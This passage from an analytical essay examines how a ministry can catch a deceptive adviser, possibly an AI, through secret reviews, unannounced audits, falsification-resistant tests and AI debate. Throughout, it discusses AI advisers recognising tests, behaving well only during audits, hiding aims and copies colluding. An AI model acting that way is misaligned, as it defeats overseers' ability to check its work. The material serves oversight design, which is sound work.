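Banks objected to the remaining secrecy, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. The Fed announced the same month that it would seek public comment on its models. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out the plan, which the board approved that October. The Fed published its models' equations, variables and coefficients, and proposed to invite comments every year on the imaginary recession and any important change to the models.

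*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes a timetable in which the Fed would publish a draft recession scenario around 15 October but test banks' balance sheets as they stood on 30 September. A bank therefore couldn't rearrange most of its business for the test after seeing that year's scenario. But it could spend the whole year adapting to the Fed's models, which would mostly stay the same.

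In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the hypothetical recession for that year's stress test and froze banks' stress-related capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. On 30 September it adopted the final rules by six votes to one, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules require annual public input and average each bank's results over two years.

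TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, adds that the averaging will begin in 2028. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two hypothetical market shocks each year. The Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a hedge against only one will be less useful.

#### The case for disclosure

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the Fed's stress tests had limited transparency, results that swung unreasonably from year to year, and no "meaningful appeals process", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that the test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. His argument resembles the cryptographers' case for publishing a cipher.

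Aiken and colleagues expected comments from academics, analysts and banks to improve the models. They also argued that banks could plan better if they knew how the test would treat a new line of business. Leitner and Williams's model predicts this benefit for banks that secrecy makes too cautious. But Aiken and colleagues acknowledged in the memo that disclosure could lead banks to rely on the same models, or delay changes while risks built up in areas the test treated lightly.

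#### The case against

The dissenting vote came from Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision. In a speech, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), he compared full disclosure to giving out the test questions in advance. His best example of gaming is the "macro hedge", a short-term financial contract that some banks began using in the late 2010s. It paid out in a deep recession like the one in the test, and it was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. These contracts reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, but in a real downturn they would have become too expensive to keep renewing.

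This example supports Barr's claim that banks will exploit what they know about a test. But it happened while the full models were still secret, so secrecy didn't prevent it. Supervisors had to notice the hedges and deal with them separately.

When the board approved the proposal, Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, also warned that banks would object where the models overstated their losses and keep quiet where the models understated them. Even if every comment were correct, the models would gradually become too lenient. A ministry that asked advisers to comment on its review method would have the same problem, since a deceiver would be unlikely to report the gap they meant to use.

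Barr also pointed out that three groups of revised models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed answered that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last. The dispute is partly about the Fed's changes to the models, so a fall in capital requirements wouldn't by itself show that disclosure had caused gaming.

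In February 2026, Barr argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate, because the Fed had frozen capital requirements at outdated levels. This is better evidence of delay than of gaming. How much banks adapt will only become clear after several rounds under the new rules, and even then it may be hard to tell a safer bank from one that has only learned the models.

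Barr's alternative is to keep the models secret but stop using the results to set capital requirements. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, and the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish its models for comment. A ministry could similarly keep the results of a secret review out of its promotion decisions. That would reassure honest advisers but would do little to deter someone who cares only about getting B chosen.

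### Questionnaires too intricate to work out

A reviewer can also ask questions openly while making the right answers hard to work out. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2012 model, the listener announces the conditions for acceptance. Their *Complex Questionnaires* (2014) instead assumes that a cheat sees only certain patterns in the answers that pass.

Suppose a university wants scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field directly, a cheat may notice that every accepted applicant who said no to one field said yes to the other two. The cheat can then pass by following that pattern.

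The university could instead ask applicants whether they know each of three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economics and history. A scholar interested in exactly two of these fields knows one of the books, and a scholar interested in all three knows them all. The university therefore accepts applicants who answer yes to exactly one question or to all three. One answer is no longer enough to infer another with certainty. A cheat who can only spot links between pairs of answers has to guess among eight combinations, four of which pass.

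Glazer and Rubinstein represent a cheat's skill with a number, *d*. A cheat of level *d* can spot any rule by which the answers to *d* questions determine the answer to another. The cheat in the example has *d* = 1. A cheat with *d* = 2 can see that the answers about two of the books determine the answer about the third, and always passes.

More questions can restore the protection, if the university chooses them well. When there are *n* acceptable types of applicant and *m* questions whose answers show no pattern the cheat can spot, the chance of cheating successfully is at most

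*n*/2^*m*.

With six acceptable types, Glazer and Rubinstein's method allows ten such questions against a cheat with *d* = 1, who passes about 0.6 per cent of the time. For any fixed level of skill, the cheat's chance of passing falls towards zero very quickly as the number of acceptable types grows. Honest applicants lose nothing, because they answer truthfully and the university accepts exactly those it wants.

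A longer questionnaire isn't always safer. In one example, adding a fourth question raises the cheat's chance of passing from 75 to 80 per cent. If *d* is at least *n* − 1, the cheat always passes, whatever the questions are.

#### What survives against a capable AI

The protection depends on Glazer and Rubinstein's assumption that the cheat cannot copy a complete set of accepted answers or work out from the questions what kind of person the university wants. They acknowledge that someone who could work this out could probably find answers that pass.

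A capable AI adviser may well be able to do so. It probably knows what the three books are about and could guess why a university would ask about them together. If it has seen accepted files, it can imitate one. It can also look for patterns across many answers at once, which amounts to a high value of *d*.

Intricate questions might still defeat an AI that has no examples to copy and can't guess what the reviewer wants. This is realistic, since the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study often misjudged what a test was about. But a ministry can't easily hide what kind of payments system it wants. The adviser knows that the minister wants one that is reliable, affordable and on time, so it can answer every question as an honest supporter of such a system would. More intricate questions don't prevent this if the reviewers can't check the answers.

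### How secrets get out

Even a well-hidden method may not stay secret. If 20 people know it and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is about 13 per cent. Reviewers change jobs, train their successors and talk to friends, and the ministry may never learn that one of them has disclosed something.

Advisers can also work out a secret standard from verdicts. If the reviewers' margin is a fixed number between 0 and 20 per cent, each verdict on a well-chosen estimate can halve the range of possibilities. Five verdicts narrow it to less than one percentage point. A deceiver doesn't need to submit all five files, because the verdicts on colleagues' honest mistakes supply the same information. Drawing a new margin for each file prevents this, although verdicts will still gradually reveal the range from which the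 margins are drawn.

An AI adviser can learn a published review method without anyone deliberately passing it on. Developers train language models on public text, which may include test questions, model answers and discussions of how reviewers work. Some test designers add a unique string of characters, known as a canary, so that developers can find the material and leave it out of the training data. This works only if developers cooperate, and it misses paraphrases that lack the string. Even an AI that has never seen the exact questions may have learned what that kind of review looks for.

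A leak can do more harm than open publication, because deceivers have more reason than honest advisers to look for the secret. In the earlier example of a known review, 95 deceivers and 810 honest advisers passed. Suppose the ministry hides the method, but the deceivers obtain it anyway and 95 of them still pass. Honest advisers prepare less well, and only 675 pass. The share of deceivers among those who pass rises from 10.5 to about 12.3 per cent. The minister may also trust the result more, believing that nobody could have prepared.

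### Fairness, appeal and outside scrutiny

Secrecy favours people with connections even when nobody intends to deceive. An adviser who used to work with the reviewers will know roughly what they look for, while a newcomer has to guess. The Fed's policy of telling every bank the same things made official disclosures equal, but no such policy can take away the knowledge people gain from experience.

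An adviser also can't properly contest a rejection without knowing the reason for it. Suppose the reviewers reject an honest estimate because their spreadsheet contains an error. If they keep the calculation secret, the adviser can't point out the error, and the ministry may reject other good estimates for the same reason. Reviewers could also hide laziness or favouritism by claiming that any explanation would help deceivers.

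The ministry can reduce these drawbacks without publishing everything. The Fed had an independent internal unit examine its models while they were secret. The ministry could go further and let an outside examiner, bound to confidentiality, study the method and try to get planted faults past it. It could also give a separate appeal panel full access to the file and the reviewers' reasoning. With both measures, more people would know the secret, so the examiner should also test whether the review would still work if the method leaked.

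A rejected adviser should normally see the questions and reasons that decided the case, even if the rest of the method stays secret. The ministry can then retire those questions, which makes the explanation less useful to the next deceiver. Publishing the whole method can't be undone once advisers have read it, so the ministry should consult on whether to publish before releasing the details, as Barr argued the Fed should have done.

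## Unannounced audits

An unannounced audit is a check whose timing the adviser cannot foresee, even after reading the ministry's whole review method. When reviewers draw questions at random for every file, the adviser still knows that a review is coming and has time to prepare, which is not the case with an unannounced audit.

Surprise matters most for things an adviser can fix quickly. Suppose advisers have to keep notes of every meeting with a supplier. An adviser who hears on Monday that auditors are coming on Friday can make up six months of notes by then. Without the warning, the adviser has to keep notes all year or risk having none to show. Surprise adds less when preparation is slow. Nobody can turn a failed trial with ten banks into a successful one in a week, so the ministry loses little by announcing the inspection.

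An adviser with a hidden aim can respond to unannounced audits by behaving well all the time, in which case the minister gets honest advice. Or the adviser can find a way to tell audits from ordinary work and behave well only during audits.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers took the second approach with the test-detecting software in its diesel cars. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. The software recognised this test from readings such as steering wheel position and engine running time.

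In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had engineers at West Virginia University fit portable instruments to three diesel cars and drive them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens met the US limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the excess.

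Volkswagen offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator kept testing, and in 2015 it ran one part of the laboratory cycle repeatedly and again measured high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September. The software was in about 482,000 cars in the United States and, by the company's count, about 11 million worldwide.

If a regulator had taken a Volkswagen diesel from a dealer without warning and run the standard emissions cycle, the car would have passed, because its software would have detected the test. Researchers found the excess emissions by measuring them in conditions that the software didn't treat as a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under driving conditions it would not describe in advance. A ministry that sends an adviser the usual five questions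 on an unexpected day repeats the regulators' original mistake, because the adviser can still recognise the questions.

### Reopening an old recommendation

The ministry can avoid this problem by auditing work that the adviser has already finished. Suppose the payments contract went to B two years ago. The ministry picks the file at random from the past five years of recommendations, and copies it and the related messages before telling the adviser. The auditors trace each important claim to its source. They find out who suggested the three foreign banks as references, where the eighteen-month deadline came from, and whether anyone asked A to quote for its faster package. They call customers of B whom the adviser never mentioned. Then they compare the forecasts in the file with what happened.

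The adviser wrote the file without knowing whether anyone would reopen it, and can't improve it now. Auditing past files also helps with an AI adviser that can recognise tests, because the model was doing real work when it wrote them.

If auditors have a 10 per cent chance of drawing a given file each year, they have about a 41 per cent chance of reopening it at least once in five years. But an audit in the fourth year deters only an adviser who will still have something to lose by then. It also comes too late to stop the minister from choosing B, although it may be in time to stop the ministry from renewing the contract.

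Results alone are weak evidence of deception, because good advice can turn out badly. Suppose an honest adviser's recommendations succeed 80 per cent of the time and a deceiver's 50 per cent. Over five contracts, the deceiver has an 81 per cent chance of at least two failures, and the honest adviser has a 26 per cent chance. If 10 per cent of advisers are deceivers, about three-quarters of those with two or more failures will be honest. The auditors therefore need to judge the advice by what the adviser could have known at the time, and they can learn more about this from tracing the sources than from the outcome.

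The direction of the errors can also reveal bias. The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on auditors' responsibilities for fraud, similarly requires auditors of company accounts to compare management's earlier estimates with the actual outcomes and to use the comparison when they assess whether management is biased. If an honest adviser is equally likely to err in either direction, the chance that at least nine of ten errors favour B is about 1 per cent. But people tend to be optimistic about anything they recommend, so the auditors should check whether the adviser was equally optimistic about other suppliers.

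### Random or regular timing

Economists have studied whether inspections should come at random or on fixed dates. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a principal who hires an agent for a long project. The project can end in a breakthrough, which work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which work helps to prevent. An inspection reveals whether the agent has shirked, and the principal fires an agent who has. The principal wants the cheapest schedule of inspections that keeps the agent working throughout.

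Suppose that work only prevents breakdowns. An agent who shirks runs a 50 per cent risk each year of a breakdown that ends the project, and an agent who works runs none. The principal can inspect every two years on average, always at the end of a year. If inspections come exactly every second year, an agent who starts shirking just after one has only a 25 per cent chance of reaching the next one before a breakdown, so the threat of dismissal does little to deter shirking. If the principal instead tosses a coin each year to decide whether to inspect, the average gap is still two years, but the chance that an inspection comes before a breakdown is 33 per cent, however long ago the last inspection was.

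Now suppose that work only produces breakthroughs. An agent who works has a 50 per cent chance each year of finishing the project, while one who shirks never finishes. A shirker waits two years on average for the first inspection under either schedule, so both deter equally well if the agent is patient. But fixed dates require fewer inspections, because an honest agent often finishes before one falls due. On average, the principal carries out a third of an inspection per project with fixed dates and half of one with coin tosses.

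Ball and Knoepfle prove that random inspections are best if an agent's work mainly prevents breakdowns, while periodic inspections are best if it mainly speeds up breakthroughs.

The result for breakdowns changes if inspections often miss the evidence. Random timing sometimes produces two inspections in quick succession, and the second will then probably find nothing new. If inspections are imprecise enough, a regular schedule is best even for preventing breakdowns. If they are fairly precise, the best schedule has a fixed period without inspections, then some chance of one at the end of that period, and after that a constant chance at each moment until the next inspection.

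Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, reach a similar compromise with a different model. A regulator inspects a firm whose quality changes over time and depends partly on its effort. The regulator publishes its findings, and the firm profits from a good reputation. Random inspections are best for sustaining effort, because a firm that knows the dates has a strong reason to improve just before an inspection and little reason to keep working at it afterwards. Regular reviews are better for gathering information, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality.

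When both purposes matter, the regulator should leave recently inspected firms alone for a set time. It should then inspect some of them immediately and put the rest on a list for random inspection, where a firm's chance of being inspected doesn't depend on how long it has waited.

#### Which case advice resembles

Two considerations favour random audits of advice on the payments system. The minister relies on the adviser mainly to avoid a disastrous choice, so the work is closer to preventing a breakdown than to seeking a breakthrough. A deceiver who plans to leave once B has won also cares little about an audit due in two years' time. The ministry could use fixed dates to review an adviser whose job is to find new ideas, such as a scientist looking for a cheaper way to settle payments, because that work is closer to the breakthrough case.

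Audits of advice are imprecise, which weakens the case for random timing. If the adviser misled the minister with true statements, a second audit of the same file by the same method will probably miss the deception again. The ministry should therefore space out audits of any one file or have the second team use different methods. It should also schedule a review before each major decision, in addition to the random audits, because the minister needs information about an adviser before relying on them for something important.

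A period without audits is less risky for the ministry than for a restaurant inspector, because the ministry's auditor can go back through old files. The inspector can't see how clean the kitchen was three months ago, but the auditor can review a recommendation that the adviser wrote the day after the last audit. The audit then needs to be a surprise mainly to stop the adviser from altering records or agreeing on a story with the supplier.

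The agents in these models prefer not to work. The models don't cover an adviser who behaves perfectly for years while waiting for one valuable decision. Random audits of that adviser's earlier files would find nothing wrong, however well the ministry timed them.

### Unannounced visits on a predictable schedule

An inspection can be unannounced and still be easy to predict. US nursing homes never learn the date of their routine inspection in advance, but the rules require one at least every 15 months, and about one a year on average. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that 74 per cent of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For about the first 35 weeks after an inspection, the risk of another was close to zero.

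The study measured effort mainly by staffing, using daily payroll records. Effort declined over the first 20 weeks after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check on problems they found. It stayed low in the middle of the cycle and rose as the next inspection approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern. The mix of patients hardly changed over the cycle, which makes it less likely that the homes were admitting healthier people at certain times. Homes in states with shorter cycles increased their effort sooner, as expected if they were responding to the risk of inspection.

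Gandhi and colleagues then modelled the homes' behaviour to estimate the effects of other inspection schedules. They calculated that the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing truly unpredictable, without adding any inspections, would save 10 per cent more lives, the same gain as carrying out 10 per cent more inspections on the current pattern. But regulators would have 2.7 per cent less information about the homes in an average week. Fixed dates would save 12.9 per cent fewer lives than the current schedule and give regulators less than 1 per cent more information.

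Random timing helps because even a small risk of inspection raises effort a lot, while a large risk raises it only a little more. A steady, modest risk therefore produces more effort over the year than a high risk concentrated in a few months. These gains are simulated, since no regulator has tried the change. But the records directly show that effort falls after each inspection, and a ministry that promised to audit every adviser once a year could expect a similar drop.

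### Surprise in financial auditing

Company staff who have watched auditors work for years can learn their usual procedures, which makes it easier to hide fraud. The IAASB standard therefore requires auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable. They can vary what they do, when they do it or how much they test. For example, they might examine an account that would normally be too small to matter, change how they draw a sample, or visit a site unannounced. They use their professional judgement to decide how far to go. According to the IAASB, the revised standard applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

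The US rules are similar. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, asks them in *Auditing Standard 13* to vary their procedures from year to year. The standard's examples include unannounced procedures and, for a company with several sites, changing which ones they test. The PCAOB also planned to choose more of the audits it inspects at random, partly to make its own inspections harder to predict, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021).

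In practice, auditors are often predictable. The Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, examined 32 audits by 13 firms and found that 13 of the audits had no adequate element of unpredictability (*Insufficient audit procedures in response to fraud risks*, 2025). In one, the auditors had announced in advance which warehouses they would visit to count stock. Some auditors presented a procedure they repeated every year, such as the same sampling, as their unpredictable element, though management would have expected it. The regulator contrasted this with an auditor who visited building projects without notice, choosing large and small ones at different stages of completion, and checked the reported progress against the actual progress.

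The AFM chose audits with several fraud risks, so the figure of 13 in 32 may not hold for Dutch audits in general. It also did not measure how much fraud the predictable audits missed. But a rule already required these auditors to be unpredictable. A ministry that only told its reviewers to be unpredictable might get the same result, and would do better to have someone outside the team draw the files and dates.

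### Hospitals during an inspection

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months, usually for a week. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) tested whether patients did better during these visits in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*. Using records of older and disabled patients covered by Medicare at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, they compared people admitted during a visit with people admitted to the same hospital in the three weeks before and after. The hospitals didn't choose the dates, so the two groups should have been alike, and their recorded characteristics were similar.

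| | Admitted in a visit week | Admitted in other weeks | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of admissions | 244,787 | 1,462,339 | |
| Died within 30 days, all hospitals | 7.03% | 7.21% | −0.12 points |
| Died within 30 days, major teaching hospitals | 5.93% | 6.41% | −0.38 points |

Across all hospitals, the difference is about one fewer death for every 830 patients. This effect is small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.22 to −0.01 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Barnett and colleagues also shuffled the visit dates at random 1,000 times, and the real fall in deaths was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes this produced. They found no significant change in the other outcomes they studied, such as certain infections and deaths from cardiac arrest.

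It isn't clear what the staff did differently. According to Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggested that doctors may have concentrated better under observation, but wanted further work to establish which changes in behaviour had mattered.

The hospitals couldn't prepare in the weeks before a surprise inspection, but they could still improve once the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors saw somewhat better care than patients normally received. An audit of old advice avoids this problem. An adviser may become more careful when the auditors arrive, but that affects only the files the adviser writes from then on.

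### What the audits cost

Unannounced audits interrupt other work. Anupam Jena, a practising physician who co-wrote the hospital study, called a visit "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die* (2017). The researchers had thought that the distraction might harm patients, but found the opposite. An audit of a ministry may do harm if it takes an adviser away from an urgent decision, so the ministry could let the adviser postpone an interview, as long as the auditors have already secured the records.

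The audits also take up staff time. If a ministry produces 100 files a year and keeps each one open to audit for five years, a 10 per cent yearly chance of audit means reopening 50 files a year. At two weeks each, that would occupy more than two full-time auditors. The ministry could save time by selecting important files more often and trivial ones very rarely.

Honest advisers may resent the checks. In a 2006 experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, one participant decided how much to do for another, who could either set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most participants did less when the other person set a minimum, and those who reacted badly tended to see it as a sign of distrust. An audit is different from a minimum, so this may not carry over directly. But it suggests that the ministry should draw files by lot from everyone's work, including that of senior advisers,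 because an adviser whom a manager has singled out has more reason to take offence. It also suggests that the ministry should tell people when an audit has found nothing wrong.

Advisers who know that auditors may read a file years later may also write less down and do their persuading in conversation. The ministry would therefore need to specify what every file must contain, including who supplied each piece of evidence, and treat a missing record as an audit finding.

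Finally, the good conduct may end when the inspectors leave. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that nursing homes responded to an inspection by bringing in more and better staff and improving patients' care, but nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as it was over. The ratings still predicted which homes were better, although they probably overstated how good the homes were. In reply to the hospital study, the Joint Commission urged hospitals to treat every week as if inspectors were there, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*. Hospitals have little reason to follow that advice if inspectors judge only what they see during the visit. Advisers have more reason to follow it, provided that the ministry reopens old files and acts on what it finds.

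## Checks that still work when the adviser knows them

Some checks don't depend on surprise. The ministry can publish the date, the banks and the pass mark for the ten-bank trial, and supplier B will still have to move ten banks to pass. A check like this works if nobody can pass without the quality the minister wants, or if faking that quality would take more money or effort than it's worth to the adviser or supplier.

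### Announced audits of village roads

Some of the best evidence for announced checks comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a field experiment in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its ordinary annual budget. A local team bought the materials and hired the workers, so it could bill for rock it never bought or for labour that villagers had donated.

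A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose areas where every village in the study was certain to be audited. Officials there learned of the audit after settling the budget but before construction began. A letter later told them what the auditors would examine, and they knew that the auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

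Olken measured the theft without relying on the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten holes at random points in each road and measured the layers of material. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Villagers knew a study was under way, but nobody told them about the engineers in advance. The missing money was the gap between what a village reported spending and what the road seemed to have cost. Olken also built four short test roads to estimate how much material disappears without any theft.

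| Spending examined | Missing without an announced audit | Missing with one | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 points | 0.058 |
| Road and related works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 points | 0.034 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if audits had no effect. The result for related works held up under other methods of analysis, but one method reduced the estimate for the road alone to 4.8 points, with a p-value of 0.12. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

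The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected. The auditors visited some villages during construction and others only afterwards, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. The estimates suggest that officials spent more on the roads rather than just keeping tidier accounts, but that result was not statistically significant.

About a fifth of the money still went missing, because even a guaranteed audit might not lead to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and could not prove theft. Audits appeared to work best where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Missing spending there fell to about 6 per cent.

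Some of the misconduct may also have shifted to hiring, because the auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Overall, only 30 per cent of households had such work. Olken calls this suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another. They might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. A ministry that announces an audit of costs should also monitor what the audit leaves out, such as who gets the consultancy contracts.

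Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. But the experiment ran only once, and Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors they dealt with year after year.

### Tests that allow for faking

A deceiver may be able to fake even a practical trial, though doing so takes resources. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for a decision maker who knows that results can be faked. Their main example is a carmaker that can cheat on an emissions test, but the reasoning also fits the payments trial.

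Suppose the trial measures how many banks a supplier can move each month, and the minister wants a supplier only if its true speed is at least 10. The contract is worth £40 million to the supplier. A supplier can look faster than it is by lending the trial extra engineers, which costs it £10 million for each additional bank per month. If the pass mark is 10, a supplier with a true speed between 6 and 10 can profit by faking a pass.

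The ministry can prevent this by raising the pass mark to 14. A supplier with a true speed of 9 would have to spend £50 million to reach it, more than the contract is worth. One with a true speed of 10 would have to spend £40 million, which it can just afford. Every supplier the minister wants can now pass, and any other supplier would lose money by doing so.

The drawback is that good suppliers have to exaggerate too. One with a true speed of 12 must spend £20 million on extra engineers to be sure of passing. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test requires it. A good supplier that refuses to exaggerate may lose the contract.

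Sometimes the ministry can't set the mark high enough to make faking unprofitable. If no supplier can plausibly show a speed above 12, one with a true speed of 9 can spend £30 million to fake a 12, win approval worth £40 million, and keep £10 million. The ministry can instead give a supplier that honestly scores 9 a 25 per cent chance of approval. That chance is also worth £10 million, so the supplier gains nothing by faking, and the minister accepts it a quarter of the time instead of always.

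This is the best test if true speeds are spread evenly from 4 to 12 and the minister's gain or loss is proportional to the distance from 10. If faking cost half as much, the best test would approve even the top score only half the time. A minister would struggle to defend choosing a weak supplier by lottery, but a smaller contract worth £10 million to an honest supplier would remove the temptation to fake just as well.

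A test provides no information if faking takes no effort and nobody can detect it. A written file may come close to meeting these conditions, because an AI adviser can rewrite one with almost no effort.

#### What detection adds

Detection can make a test useful even when faking is free. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a decision maker who learns how often an adviser fakes results but not which results are fake. Suppose an adviser puts forward 300 suppliers over several years, of which 100 are good. The minister gains 1 point from each good supplier approved and loses 1 from each bad one. Without faking, the test sorts them like this:

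| | Strong result | Borderline result | Weak result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good suppliers | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 200 bad suppliers | 0 | 33 | 167 |

Half of the borderline suppliers are good, which is just enough for the minister to approve them, so an honest adviser gets 133 approvals. If the adviser disguises some bad suppliers as good ones, more bad suppliers end up in the borderline group. The minister knows this and rejects the whole group. The adviser can disguise up to 100 bad suppliers before the minister also stops trusting strong results, but disguising 100 produces only 133 strong results, so the adviser gets no more approvals than by being honest.

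The minister gains 67 points from this test, compared with 100 from full information and none without a test. A test with many more grades would raise the gain to about 76. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when suppliers are either good or bad, the best test with perfect detection gives the minister at least half of what full information would.

A minister who could promise to reject every supplier whenever faking was detected would get all 100 points. That promise is hard to keep when some of the rejected suppliers are clearly good. Detection is also imperfect in practice, although faking is easier to detect in a trial than in a written argument. The ministry could record every engineer who worked on the trial and require B to keep the same number on the contract.

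### Advisers who expose each other

Supplier A may be the ministry's cheapest means of finding B's faults, since it has a strong interest in finding them and may understand them better than the ministry does. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when such competition brings out the facts. They assumed the decision maker could verify any evidence the parties provided, so a party could withhold facts but not misstate them.

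In a choice between A and B, the facts favour one supplier, which therefore has a reason to reveal them. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows how this protects the decision maker. If the minister were about to choose wrongly, the supplier with the better case could prove it and change the minister's mind. For example, if B needs thirty months, A could produce B's record on a similar project.

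Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and suitably sceptical decision maker may not need a rival, because they can treat silence as a bad sign. A less expert decision maker can rely on competition if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A and B are opposed on who should win the contract, but both profit if the ministry replaces the old system. Neither has a reason to tell the minister that the old system could safely run for another three years.

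Rivals are less useful when nobody can verify what they claim. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes two experts who know the truth and can say anything. If both lean the same way, the decision maker does just as well by consulting only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, consulting both helps, unless both are so extreme that neither reveals anything. A and B each want the contract whatever the truth is, so the minister should focus mainly on what they can prove.

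*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models advisers who can conceal evidence but not falsify it. When disclosure is expensive, adding a second adviser can leave the decision maker worse off, even if the two advisers have opposite aims. Each expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker closer to the truth anyway, so each has less reason to disclose their own. When concealment is expensive, the same expectation gives each less reason to hide evidence, and a second adviser always helps. The ministry could therefore pay A's reasonable costs of producing documents and fine any supplier that hides a known problem.

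#### Debate between AI systems

AI safety researchers have proposed a similar contest, called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

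| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | A single adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped human judges, but their final accuracy was only a little better than guessing. Combining their votes, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall in accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. All the AI judges are now old models, so newer ones might do better.

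The debaters disagreed because the experimenters assigned them opposite sides. Carro and colleagues also had to tell them to keep to opposed lines of argument, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words. A ministry that sets two copies of one model against each other assigns their roles but doesn't know whether they share a hidden aim. A copy that secretly favours B could argue hard for A on price and never mention the thirty months.

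*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) models competing persuaders who eventually reveal everything the decision maker needs if their interests differ even slightly, but who can keep their advantage if their interests are identical. Two copies of a model with the same hidden aim might keep their advantage in this way. Rewarding one copy for defeating the other could give them opposed interests. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of reward in training, though their critic also learned to exploit the judge.

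A critic from another company is less likely to share the adviser's aim, so it might expose a deliberate distortion, but it may still miss an error that both models make. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved.

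### Changing the payments decision

#### Sources the adviser did not choose

The ministry's reviewers called three satisfied banks that the adviser had picked. If B has 40 customers and 10 are unhappy, the adviser can easily find three happy ones. A random draw of five would include at least one unhappy customer about 78 per cent of the time. The ministry should take its list of customers from public contract records where it can, and add B's largest customers to the draw.

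Another part of Olken's experiment shows why the adviser or supplier shouldn't control who gets asked. Some villagers received anonymous comment forms about the road. When schools handed out the forms, missing spending fell by roughly 5 to 9 points, although some of the estimates were not statistically significant. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, missing spending didn't fall, and the comments were more favourable.

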